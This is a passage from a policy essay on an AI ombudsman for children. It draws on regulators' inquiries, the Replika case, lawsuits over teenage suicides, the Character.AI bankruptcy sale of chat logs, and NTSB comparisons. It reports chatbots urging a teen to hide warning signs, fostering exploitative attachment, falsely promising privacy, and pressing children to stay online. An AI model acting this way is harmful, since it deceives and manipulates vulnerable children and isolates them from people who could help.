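Outside testing could not uncover the last two. A tester can show that a chatbot encourages a child to keep secrets, but not that an engineer had warned about it in March and a manager had rejected the fix because users would spend less time in the app. With documents showing this, an ombudsman could make a finding about the company's decision without having to work out how rare harmful messages ought to be.

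As of December 2026, the FTC had published its questions but no findings. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that the companies were cooperating and data was arriving, and that he expected to release the report "sometime next year". These studies usually take about five years, by which time the 14-year-old girl in the earlier example would be 19. Ferguson said the agency had chosen only a few companies so that it could report before the industry changed beyond recognition. Even so, a 2027 report will describe many products that have since changed.

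The study cannot itself result in a fine for an unsafe chatbot, although companies can face penalties for failing to reply or for filing false reports. But Ferguson said the results would inform the agency's enforcement strategy, so the companies are answering an agency that may later sue them. The threat of a lawsuit gives them reason both to take the questions seriously and to have lawyers remove anything helpful from the answers. An ombudsman that could not punish anyone might get franker replies, but the difference would probably be small because it could still refer a case to a regulator.

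The FTC can also investigate with enforcement in mind. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported an investigation in September, and in October the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents. Neither is part of the companion chatbot study.

### Italy's case against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped the chatbot Replika before asking most of its questions. It had opened the case on its own initiative after reading press reports about Replika and making preliminary checks. Its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) describes what followed.

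On 2 February 2023 the authority issued an urgent order restricting the use of Italian users' data by Luka, the American company that runs Replika. Its concerns included the lack of any age filter and replies unsuitable for children. Luka blocked access from Italy. The authority sent its detailed questions on 6 April, and Luka answered on 8 May with information that a tester could not have discovered by using the app. It said that it improved its model using users' reactions, their ratings of conversations, and short extracts from chats, after removing names and other identifying details and shuffling the extracts.

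In June the authority agreed to suspend the restriction if Luka met six conditions. These included an age screen on every registration page, a waiting period to stop children from immediately entering a different date of birth, and a way to report inappropriate replies. Luka said in July that it had met them all. But the waiting period lasted 24 hours, and if users said during a chat that they were under 18, the app sent them back to the age screen to confirm their age. A determined 12-year-old could get past both measures by lying about their age.

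The authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 and opened a new inquiry into how the company had trained its model, according to Garante privacy's *AI* (2025). The authority also ordered Luka to comply with the law, according to EDPB's *AI* (2025), a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website. The legal provisions cited in the summary cover the grounds for using personal data, openness with users, and building privacy into a product. Luka challenged the decision in court.

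The cause of the changes is clearer here than in Australia. Luka wrote in a letter of March 2023, before it had received the detailed questions, that it had introduced measures against underage use following the authority's order. The questions led Luka to explain how it used children's and adults' conversations, but it had introduced the block and the age screen because of the order. The authority fined Luka nearly two years after those changes. An ombudsman could have asked the questions and reported publicly that Replika had no age filter, but could not have made Luka close the service to Italians while it built one.

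### Trade secrets

A chatbot company will probably object that its hidden instructions, safety tests and revenue are trade secrets. Regulators have mostly responded by demanding the information anyway and limiting what they publish. In a letter sent with its order, the FTC (2025) promised companies ten days' notice before disclosing anything they had marked confidential. It will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously.

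eSafety named the companies but withheld some sensitive details. In its charts, it also replaced the number of models each company used with percentages. This did not hide very much. Every percentage for Nomi's models is a multiple of one-sixth, so Nomi probably had six.

The FTC's approach would suit an AI ombudsman badly. A regulator can leave a company's name out of a report and still sue it, but publicity is the only sanction an ombudsman has. A finding that "three of seven companies" rejected a safety measure would not help a parent decide whether to delete an app. The ombudsman should name the company and describe what it chose to do. It should keep the exact wording of instructions and the filter settings private, because people could use those details to get around the filters.

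Companies would dispute what the ombudsman could publish, so it should give them a short, fixed time to object beforehand. This would also satisfy the Irish rule that anyone a report criticises must have a chance to answer.

### Companies abroad

The companies in the Australian and Italian cases answered foreign regulators, which is encouraging for a small country that wants an AI ombudsman. Even after Chub AI had left Australia, it answered eSafety's questions about the previous three months. A company that wants users in a country, or a place in its app stores, has some reason to answer that country's government.

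A company's distance causes regulators more trouble when they try to punish it. Luka began its answers to the Italian authority by claiming that its only establishment in the European Union was in the Netherlands. The location matters because EU data protection law generally gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main establishment.

The same authority fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision in March 2026 at OpenAI's request. PPC Land (2026) reports that the ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point, which affects how European regulators handle cross-border cases. Luka may try a similar argument. An ombudsman would impose no fines that a court could annul, and an authority keeps what it has learned even if its fine is annulled. But a company could still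 challenge an ombudsman's right to demand documents, so the statute should state that the office covers any chatbot available to children in the country, wherever the company is based.

The law can't stop a chatbot company from withdrawing from a country, as Chub AI did when it blocked Australia. A school can't avoid a children's ombudsman this way. The block was probably good for Australian children, except those who followed the app's advice about VPNs, but it ended most of the regulator's influence over the product, which stayed available elsewhere. If the company behind a very popular general chatbot threatened to do the same, parents and schools might press the ombudsman to back down.

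### Checking the answers

eSafety expects companies to answer truthfully and says so. The FTC goes further by requiring a company official to swear to the answers, warning of penalties for false reports, and demanding the documents behind them. Documents are the best of these protections, because an official can honestly swear to a misleading summary. An internal email written two years before anyone thought of an investigation is much harder to tailor to it.

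An ombudsman should combine the documents with its own tests. If a company says its chatbot sends children to a helpline, and simulated child accounts show it doesn't, the ombudsman can demand the filter records for those accounts.

The office also needs someone who can understand the answers. eSafety asked the companies whether they used sentiment analysis, software that classifies text as positive, negative or neutral, to detect when a conversation was going badly. All four said they did not. Chai argued that it was the wrong tool for storytelling, because a character can be miserable when the child writing the story is not. Nomi said its language model already recognised distress better than a separate tool would.

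Both arguments have some merit. A modern language model may well be better than a simple classifier at noticing distress, but Nomi did not direct users to help, such as a helpline, when it detected self-harm. An official who did not know how these systems work might accept Nomi's answer too readily, or criticise the company for not using a tool it did not need.

Regulators have taken steps to reduce the work. eSafety asked only about a three-month period and defined its terms, so that the companies' answers would be easier to compare. The FTC offered each company a call to discuss its order and invited proposals to narrow it. An ombudsman could begin with a dozen questions about one kind of harm, instead of the FTC's 23 long items, and borrow specialists from a regulator for the largest cases.

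An ombudsman would still need a few engineers of its own, because even a specialist regulator can publish mistakes. eSafety's summary states in one passage that Nomi did not check replies for self-harm on 17% of its models, but the description of a chart in the same section puts the figure at 83%. If Nomi had six models, that is the difference between one unchecked model and five.

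## Court records: injury lawsuits and the Character.AI bankruptcy

A family that sues a chatbot company can, like a regulator, make it answer questions. During discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side gives the other its evidence, the family can demand internal emails, safety tests and sworn testimony. But much of that material stays between the two sides, and most injury lawsuits settle before trial. The public mainly sees the family's allegations in the complaint and the company's reply, neither of which is a court finding.

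### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide eight months earlier. Garcia alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026). Her complaint quotes messages in which a character told him it loved him and, shortly before his death, asked him to "come home". Garcia learned what the conversations contained only after he died.

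The company's main defence was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's words much as it covers the dialogue in a film. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case, because she was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She let Garcia's product liability claims proceed over the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not over the ideas its characters expressed.

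In that ruling, Conway made no finding about what the app did to Setzer, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true. Her distinction between design and expression would still be useful to an AI ombudsman, who could likewise criticise a missing age check without judging a fictional character's lines.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and did not publish the terms. The court had dismissed the case by the end of October.

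### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April, after months of conversations with ChatGPT that began with schoolwork. The Raines allege that the chatbot discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to their complaint, when he wrote that he wanted someone at home to notice a warning sign, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

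The Raines also allege in their complaint that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as their son did, and that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but no one ended the conversation or alerted his parents. If this is right, the software detected the risk, and the failure was in how OpenAI had arranged to respond to the flags.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer of November 2025. It argued that Adam Raine had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the terms of use, which required a parent's permission and banned attempts to get around safeguards. It also objected that the family had quoted the conversations selectively, and filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them.

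Both sides could be quoting accurately, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still write the message about being the first to see him. Readers outside the court have only two selections from one long log and can't tell which is more representative. An ombudsman would be well suited to reading the whole log and reporting how the replies changed over the months, without publishing the conversation.

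### Lawsuits by states

State attorneys general have sued too. Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026, asking for civil penalties and an order to stop what it called dangerous technology, according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. The article says Kentucky alleges that the company did not get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this.

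Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed in October. The central allegation, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

A state suing over a misleading safety claim has to prove what the company told the public and what it knew. It usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused one child's death. For the same reason, an ombudsman should prefer questions about what a company said and knew. But a state that wins can get a court order and a fine, which an ombudsman can't.

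### Causation when a child was already in trouble

A family's lawsuit is harder because the family has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the chatbot. The wording of this test varies slightly among American civil courts.

Both boys had other troubles. A therapist diagnosed Setzer with anxiety and a mood disorder after he had started using Character.AI, so the company could cite the diagnosis as another cause of his death and his mother could cite it as an effect of the chatbot. In Raine's case, OpenAI's defense relies on suicidal thoughts that it says began long before he first used ChatGPT. An earlier illness does not by itself excuse a company, since defendants are generally responsible for the harm they cause even when the victim was unusually fragile. But the company is responsible only if its product made things worse, and nobody can observe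 how the same child would have fared without the chatbot.

A family with no evidence except statistics could win only if chatbots more than doubled the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that out of 100,000 depressed teenagers, 20 would go to hospital for self-harm in a year without chatbots, and 30 do so with them. Chatbots would account for ten of the 30 cases, so each family would have only a one in three chance that its child was among the ten. If the families had no other evidence, all 30 would lose.

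Families have other evidence, most importantly the chat log. Their case is much stronger than the statistics imply if the teenager first mentioned a suicide plan after the chatbot had suggested one. It is weaker if the teenager raised the plan first and the chatbot only failed to respond well, though a better reply might still have saved the child. The log can show the order of events, but not what the teenager would have done without the chatbot.

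An ombudsman shouldn't try to settle whether the chatbot caused the death. The office could ask whether the company's software detected danger, what the chatbot did afterwards, whether staff had raised the problem, and whether a better response was available. Those answers would matter to other families whether or not the chatbot caused this death. A grieving parent may find them unsatisfying, but the ombudsman should not add a sentence about the cause of death just to give the parent something more.

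### What a settlement keeps private

A settlement normally ends discovery and leaves no verdict. The company's internal documents go back to its lawyers or stay under a confidentiality order, its executives do not testify in public, and other families can't learn whether the flaw behind the case was fixed. Garcia's case produced an important legal ruling and a detailed complaint, but no account tested in court of how Character.AI's filters handled her son's messages.

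It would be unfair to blame the families for settling. A trial takes years and exposes a dead child's private messages to cross-examination, while a company can offer money and end the case. Some families also negotiate changes to the product, which a verdict for damages would not require. The public has a real interest in the facts, but one bereaved family should not have to bear the whole burden of bringing them out.

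An ombudsman's report could reveal some of what a settlement hides, but it could also prejudice a jury. Jurors who had read an official report blaming a chatbot might disregard the company's defence, and a report clearing the company could defeat a family's claim just as unfairly. The Irish Act deals with this by barring most investigations once a family has gone to court. An AI ombudsman with the same rule could not examine the most serious cases, which are the ones that lead to lawsuits.

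A better rule would let the ombudsman publish findings about the product during a lawsuit, such as how often a filter missed suicidal messages, but require it to withhold anything about the child in the case. The law could also keep the ombudsman's conclusions out of the trial. American law already prevents either side in a damages suit from using a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, as evidence. The underlying emails and test results should remain available through ordinary discovery, because otherwise a company could keep a document from the plaintiffs by giving it to the ombudsman.

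Companies would reasonably object that jurors might see a report in the news and remember it even if a judge told them to ignore it. The ombudsman could reduce this problem by not publishing in the weeks before a trial. A longer delay would be a mistake, because a company could then keep a safety finding secret for years by prolonging the lawsuit.

The statute would also need to void any settlement term that stops a family from talking to the ombudsman. Otherwise, the company could buy the silence of the person who knew most about what happened.

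### The bankruptcy and the request for an ombudsman

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about the lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). Adams also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. Its app had about 12 million monthly users, including at least two million children.

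Character Technologies' bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against the company, and people with claims have to seek payment alongside its other creditors. The company also sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice it reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If a court approves such terms, a family whose child was harmed before the sale may have a claim only on whatever money the old company has left.

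The company might sell its users' conversations, among other things. Disney offered $20 million to license some of the technology but not users' data, so any buyer of the chats would be someone else. On 14 October, 39 states and the District of Columbia gave notice that they wanted protections in any sale. They cited 2.1 million American accounts whose holders had said they were under 18, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026).

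On 27 October the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, and the states backed the request two days later. A consumer privacy ombudsman is a temporary, independent expert who advises a bankruptcy judge on a proposed sale of personal data. Under section 332 of the Bankruptcy Code, the judge orders the appointment and the US Trustee chooses the person. The ombudsman can speak at the hearing and tell the judge what the company promised its customers, what privacy they could lose, and which alternatives would reduce the loss. The ombudsman cannot disclose the personal data and has no vote on the sale. The bankrupt company's estate pays the ombudsman.

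Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code requires a judge to order the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman only when, broadly, a company wants to sell personal data in a way that its own privacy policy forbids. Character Technologies argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to the anoni.net community's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the company had updated it on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer, as Smalley reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).

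This is a weakness in the law, because a company can make an ombudsman unnecessary by promising its customers less. An AI ombudsman's powers should not depend on what a company writes in its own terms.

When users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot also promised to share nothing without their permission, according to the US Trustee's filing. In a test by two American consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist wrote, "Your privacy is my top priority." A 13-year-old is far more likely to believe the character than to read the privacy policy, but the bankruptcy rules concern the policy that the company disclosed. It is fair to ask why the company released characters that gave assurances it did not intend to keep.

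### From the first hearing to the auction

Judge Brendan Shannon heard the dispute on 30 October. He indicated that he would overrule the states' and the US Trustee's objections to the sale rules, according to Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026). He did not require a privacy ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one, according to anoni.net's summary of an MLex report. At that point the only firm offer was Disney's, which did not include any chats.

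That changed in mid-November, when Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered $10 million in cash for the app and the data. The states said that the bidder had been formed a day before Character Technologies selected it, and that its owners were unknown. The proposed terms would move the chats to the buyer without users' further consent (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). Character Technologies' standard sale contract had already left out all nine conditions the states wanted, such as honoring users' earlier opt-outs.

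By 18 November the judge had ordered the appointment, and the US Trustee had chosen Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a release from Oregon's Department of Justice, credits the state's attorney general and his allies. But the US Trustee had also asked for the appointment, and the dates suggest the new bid may have mattered more than either request, because it turned a hypothetical sale of children's conversations into a real one.

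Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) summarises a 30 November release in which North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, described Thomson's task. Before the company could sell anything, she would file reports with the court that identified privacy problems and proposed protections. She had very little time, because the auction was 13 days after her appointment and the sale hearing was originally set for two days later. The data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts.

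Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale and wanted the judge to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data and the AI models trained on that data. The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge in a letter that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit the conversations (Rijo, *What the therapist bot heard*, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a higher bid. Character Technologies valued the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer belongs to an investment fund called Octave Fund I, according to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. Adults' chat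 histories would move to the new owner with the app, but Character Technologies announced that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. As of 5 December, the sale still needed the judge's approval, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

Excluding children's accounts was a large change from the November terms. The company gave no reason for it and did not mention the privacy ombudsman in its statement, so it is unclear whether she influenced the decision. The attorneys general had demanded protection for children's data, newspapers had covered the story, and the buyer may have decided that two million children's chats would cause more trouble than they were worth. The exclusion evidently did not prevent the sale, since the cash offer more than doubled.

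### An adviser to a judge

The consumer privacy ombudsman is the closest thing to an AI ombudsman that has dealt with a chatbot company so far, though the two offices would differ in several ways.

| | Consumer privacy ombudsman | Proposed AI ombudsman |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the job | One bankruptcy | Permanent |
| Subject | Privacy effects of selling personal data | Harm that AI systems do to minors |
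| Complaints from children and parents | No role in deciding them | Central to the job |
| Who receives the advice | A judge who can refuse or limit the sale | The company, parliament and the public |

The last row matters most. Thomson could not issue orders, and neither could an AI ombudsman. But Character Technologies needed a judge's approval before it could collect the buyer's money, and the judge could make following Thomson's advice a condition of that approval. This gave the company a strong reason to take her seriously. An AI ombudsman advising a solvent chatbot company would have no such leverage unless the law required a regulator or court to consider the ombudsman's advice before making a decision.

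A judge can also reject the ombudsman's advice. In the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, the privacy ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, recommended asking customers for separate consent before selling their data. The judge approved a sale without requiring that consent.

The privacy ombudsman's narrow mandate is a bigger limitation. The statutory job is to advise on the sale of personal data, not on whether the app is safe. Character.AI had voluntarily stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, and the states worried that a buyer could reverse this, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). For a 14-year-old, whether the new owner reopens those conversations probably matters more than who holds last year's conversations. The company's statement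 describes the buyer as committed to high safety standards, but that is a promise, and the buyer has no record of running a chatbot.

The comparison with a children's ombudsman fails when a chatbot company goes bankrupt. When a school closes, its pupils' files usually pass to another school or a public authority, and somebody remains answerable for what happened there. A bankrupt chatbot company's creditors, however, want to sell its records of what children confided. An AI ombudsman in the middle of an investigation could find that the company had no staff left to question and that the evidence had a new owner. The ombudsman's statute should therefore bind whoever buys the product and give the ombudsman a right to be heard in a bankruptcy.

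### Who should hold children's chat logs

Children's accounts will not go to the buyer, according to the announcement, but it does not cover what will happen to them instead. If the old company deletes the accounts, it will protect millions of children from a future leak or sale of their data, but may also destroy evidence that some of them need. If it keeps the accounts, an almost empty company will hold some of the most sensitive records that exist about children, including, according to the states, records of sexual exploitation and mental health crises.

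The sale may not exclude every child's account. If a child signed up as an adult and the company never worked out their real age, their conversations will go to the buyer with the rest. The buyer might also get conversations that a user had at 16 if that user is now 18.

Lawyers for injured children have good reason to want the logs kept for years. In many American states, the deadline for an injury claim does not start to run until the child turns 18, so a lawyer for someone harmed at 13 might need the log seven years later. But keeping every child's conversations that long for the few who sue would put all the others at risk.

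A court order to preserve evidence can affect many people outside the lawsuit. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations that users had deleted. The order lasted about four months and covered a vast number of people with no connection to the newspaper. Someone who deleted a conversation about an abusive parent that summer had no say in whether OpenAI kept a copy.

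None of the obvious holders of children's chats is satisfactory. The company has an interest in losing damaging evidence and exploiting the rest. An ombudsman would be more trustworthy, but a government archive of the chats would attract hackers and police requests, and children might reasonably stop using an office that kept one. A family can keep what is on the child's phone, but that record is often incomplete, and the child may not want a parent to read it.

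The best arrangement would probably be to keep as little data as possible and to store the important part outside the company. Once a child complained or a family sued, the company would freeze that child's log and send an encrypted copy to an independent custodian, such as a body that already stores sealed evidence for courts. The ombudsman would need the child's permission or a judge's order to open the copy. The custodian would delete it on a fixed date, after the deadline for a claim had passed.

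A bankruptcy needs a special rule because there may be no company left to receive a later complaint. The court could order the company to notify every young user, give them about 90 days to download their logs or ask for them to be preserved, and then delete everything unclaimed. The notices would have to go to the child's account and not to a parent, for the same reasons that many children don't complain.

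This would fail some of the children who most need help. A girl who still thinks of the character as her boyfriend won't ask anyone to preserve evidence against him, and by the time she sees it differently, the log will have been deleted. One answer is to keep sealed copies of the logs from accounts that the company's own software had flagged for serious danger, because those are the most likely to matter in court. But those logs would also do the most damage if they leaked. A judge could reasonably decide either way. The strongest argument for keeping them is that the company had already flagged these children, and deleting the logs would destroy the proof that it knew they were in danger.

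Deleting logs also leaves the models trained on them in place. Jones argues that a model can retain personal information from its training data, and that the company keeps the commercial benefit of the conversations even if it deletes every one. The states cite cases in which the Federal Trade Commission also ordered companies to destroy the models. In 2022, for example, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built with data from children under 13 who had used its Kurbo app. Character Technologies told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. An investigator could therefore check some of this without reading any chats.

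Destroying a model protects the children whose words were used to train it, but it also stops investigators from replaying conversations to find out how often the model produced harmful replies. According to Jones, it is still an open question whether Setzer's conversations helped train Character.AI's models. Destroying the models would make that question harder to answer. A court could instead order the company to stop using a model and give one sealed copy to the custodian, which investigators could run under supervision until the outstanding cases end.

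## Whether companies follow recommendations that carry no penalty

An AI ombudsman would usually have to rely on chatbot companies to follow its recommendations voluntarily, often at their own expense, because it would seldom be advising a judge who could order them to comply.

Public bodies quite often follow recommendations that carry no penalty. In Britain, the Financial Services Complaints Commissioner examines complaints about the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, and can only make recommendations. In 2025/26 the commissioner made 34 recommendations and the FCA rejected three, or two by the FCA's own count, according to Financial Institutions News' *Complaints Commissioner publishes Annual Report*. The FCA could have rejected all 34 without a financial penalty, though accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out.

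### Why public bodies listen

A public body answers to a parliament, which controls its budget and can use an ombudsman's critical report to make its head explain in public why it refused a recommendation. A chatbot company gets its money from customers and investors, and its executives can decline an invitation to appear before parliament if they live abroad. Parliament can still pass a law against the company, and the prospect of one may improve its behaviour beforehand. That prospect is a much weaker deterrent if the country has only five million people and the company could leave.

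A public body also shares a duty with the ombudsman. Zach's school existed to educate him, so once the Irish office showed that moving his assistant would harm his education, the two sides wanted the same thing. People at chatbot companies don't want to hurt children either, but a safer product can earn less. A companion app may gain a subscriber by keeping an unhappy child online until midnight, an incentive that schools don't have. According to Common Dreams, current and former Meta employees told Reuters that the company's permissive chatbot rules reflected an emphasis on boosting engagement.

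Finally, a public body has to deal with the ombudsman repeatedly. A health service that ignores one complaint will probably hear from the same investigators next month, and they will remember. A company such as OpenAI would be in much the same position, because it has so many young users that complaints would keep coming. A small companion app would have less reason to comply, since it might receive only a few complaints before closing, or blocking the country as Chub AI did in Australia.

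So a company has much weaker reasons than a public body to follow advice, and the comparison with a children's ombudsman fails here too. But an ombudsman without the power to fine companies could still get them to comply if refusing puts them at enough risk of a fine from a regulator. Suppose an ombudsman recommends that a companion app stop begging children not to leave, and the company expects the change to cost it $3 million a year. If refusing would bring only bad headlines that cost it $500,000, refusing is cheaper. If refusing would also create a one in ten chance of a $40 million fine, the expected cost of refusing rises to $4.5 million, and the company should accept.

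### Three comparable bodies

The table covers three bodies that give companies advice or decisions under very different arrangements. Its figures come from the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) and the annual report for 2024 by the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's decisions.

| | US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Meta's Oversight Board |
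|---|---|---|---|
| Main power | Investigates accidents and recommends changes | Decides customers' complaints, and binds the firm if the customer accepts | Orders Meta to restore or remove a post, and recommends changes to policy |
| Created by | Congress | Parliament | Meta |
| Paid for by | Congress | Financial firms, which have to pay | Meta, through a trust |
| Recent results | In 2025, closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable | In 2025/26, received 214,872 new cases about 3,322 firms | 74% of 317 recommendations implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, already its practice |

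The NTSB's record is the best evidence that advice without a penalty can change what companies do. Since 1967 it has closed more than 13,000 recommendations, and the recipients had carried out 82% of them. That figure excludes open recommendations, which probably number 2,000 or more. If nobody ever acted on any of those, the share would still be about 70%. *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (NTSB, 2009) gives 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008. The rate changed little, presumably because it is cumulative and each year adds few recommendations to the total.

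In 2025, the NTSB closed 43 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard, 36 of them (84%) as acceptable. It closed 82 to everyone else, 77 of them (94%) as acceptable. The lower rate for federal agencies is the opposite of what we would expect if public bodies had better reasons to listen than companies. The comparison is rough, though, because the second group includes states, local agencies and trade associations as well as companies. The NTSB probably also asks more of a regulator, which may have to write a rule for a whole industry, than of a company that has to fix one procedure.

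Regulators can ignore the NTSB for years. At the end of 2025, 197 of its recommendations to the same federal agencies were still open after replies that it considered unacceptable. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, which covers aviation since 2000, found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ended in unacceptable action or in a new recommendation after another crash. The railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, according to a journalism centre's count in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). Even a famous disaster may not get recommendations adopted. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and a year later the NTSB made 50 recommendations. Six months after that, the NTSB complained that many serious gaps were no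 closer to being fixed and that Congress had gone into recess without passing a final bill.

An AI ombudsman that sent its findings to a regulator might therefore wait longer for the regulator than for the company.

### What makes the NTSB's advice effective

NTSB investigators start with physical evidence. American law lets them enter an accident site, examine the wreckage and demand records, and many vehicles carry recorders. In 2025 the agency completed work on 529 recorders and other devices. In October 2024 a streetcar derailed in Somerville, Massachusetts, after its operator passed a double red signal and entered a switch at 26 mph over the speed limit. With no camera on board, the NTSB could not determine why the operator had done this. After investigators pressed for cameras, the transit authority began fitting them to all its streetcars.

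The chat log and a preserved copy of the model, its instructions and its filters are the chatbot equivalent of a flight recorder. Investigators can use them to rerun a conversation thousands of times, which they can't do with a plane crash. However, the company under investigation owns these records. Chatbot harms are also harder to detect than plane crashes, because a chatbot can hurt a child without anyone else finding out.

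Investigators can sometimes reach a conclusion even when records are missing. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the cockpit audio did not survive, and Boeing had no record of its workers opening the panel at the factory, though its own rules required one. The NTSB still established that four bolts were missing when the plane was delivered. It attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight rather than to one worker's mistake. An AI ombudsman could likewise criticise a company's practices even if nobody could explain why its chatbot sent a particular message.

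People who talk to the NTSB also have some protection. American law keeps the agency's reports out of damages suits and restricts the release of cockpit recordings. This protection is partial, because the agency publishes many of the facts it gathers and a lawyer can separately question a mechanic who spoke to it. But it makes speaking openly less risky, and chatbot engineers have nothing similar. With so many families and states suing, a company's lawyers would tell its engineers to say as little as possible. The statute creating an AI ombudsman could keep staff interviews out of damages suits while leaving emails and test results available to families.

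The NTSB also has a separate regulator to advise. The FAA can turn a recommendation into an order to inspect or ground every plane of a given type, and airlines know this when they decide whether to act early. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because the investigator sometimes has to blame the regulator. In the Alaska Airlines case, the NTSB criticised the FAA's inspections as well as Boeing. Some countries have regulators with power over chatbots, such as eSafety in Australia, but unlike airliners, few chatbots need a regulator's approval before release.

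Airlines don't attract passengers by being less safe, so safety and profit mostly align in aviation. No statute could give an AI ombudsman that advantage, and the chatbot features that most need changing may be the ones that keep people talking.

### The Financial Ombudsman Service

A court can enforce a Financial Ombudsman Service award that the customer has accepted, so the service doesn't need to persuade firms to pay. Its compliance rate would therefore barely help predict whether companies would follow an AI ombudsman's non-binding recommendations. The service is more useful as an example of what binding decisions require, including a lot of money. In 2025/26 it employed about 2,500 people and 642 contractors, and each case cost £1,174.

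Firms provide most of the Financial Ombudsman Service's funding and cannot withdraw it if they dislike a decision. From April 2026 they together owe a compulsory levy of £86 million, plus £680 for each case, according to the service. The case fee gives a bank facing a £200 complaint good reason to settle before it reaches the ombudsman.

An AI ombudsman could charge chatbot companies in the same way. At £680 per complaint, the 4,000 complaints a year suggested earlier for Australia would raise about £2.7 million. OpenAI would barely notice its share, but 200 complaints would cost Nomi £136,000, which is a lot for a company with seven employees. The fee would also give every company a reason to make complaining harder, perhaps by hiding the report button in submenus, so the ombudsman would need to control how children reach it.

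The Financial Ombudsman Service reported upholding 27% of complaints in one quarter of 2025/26, or 31% excluding motor finance. Firms find the arrangement easier to accept because the service does not always side with customers. They also have little choice, because most need the FCA's authorisation to do business, whereas a chatbot company generally has no licence it could lose.

Parliament created the Financial Ombudsman Service to resolve complaints "quickly and with minimal formality", and binding awards have made that harder. In 2024/25, claims management companies and other professional representatives brought half of its cases. The service started charging them in April 2025, and their share fell to 18%. Withdrawn or abandoned complaints also fell from 35% to 18% of the total, according to the service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. The charge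 was probably not the only cause, since motor finance complaints dropped by two-thirds in the same year. Those complaints had become stuck while courts and regulators argued over the law.

The service has nevertheless kept much of its informality. It resolved 77% of its other cases within six months, and families can still use it without a lawyer. An ombudsman can therefore have binding powers and still be quick and informal. But financial complaints usually concern money, so the service can calculate what a bank should repay. It would be much harder to calculate compensation for a girl whom a chatbot drew away from her mother over four months.

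### Meta's Oversight Board

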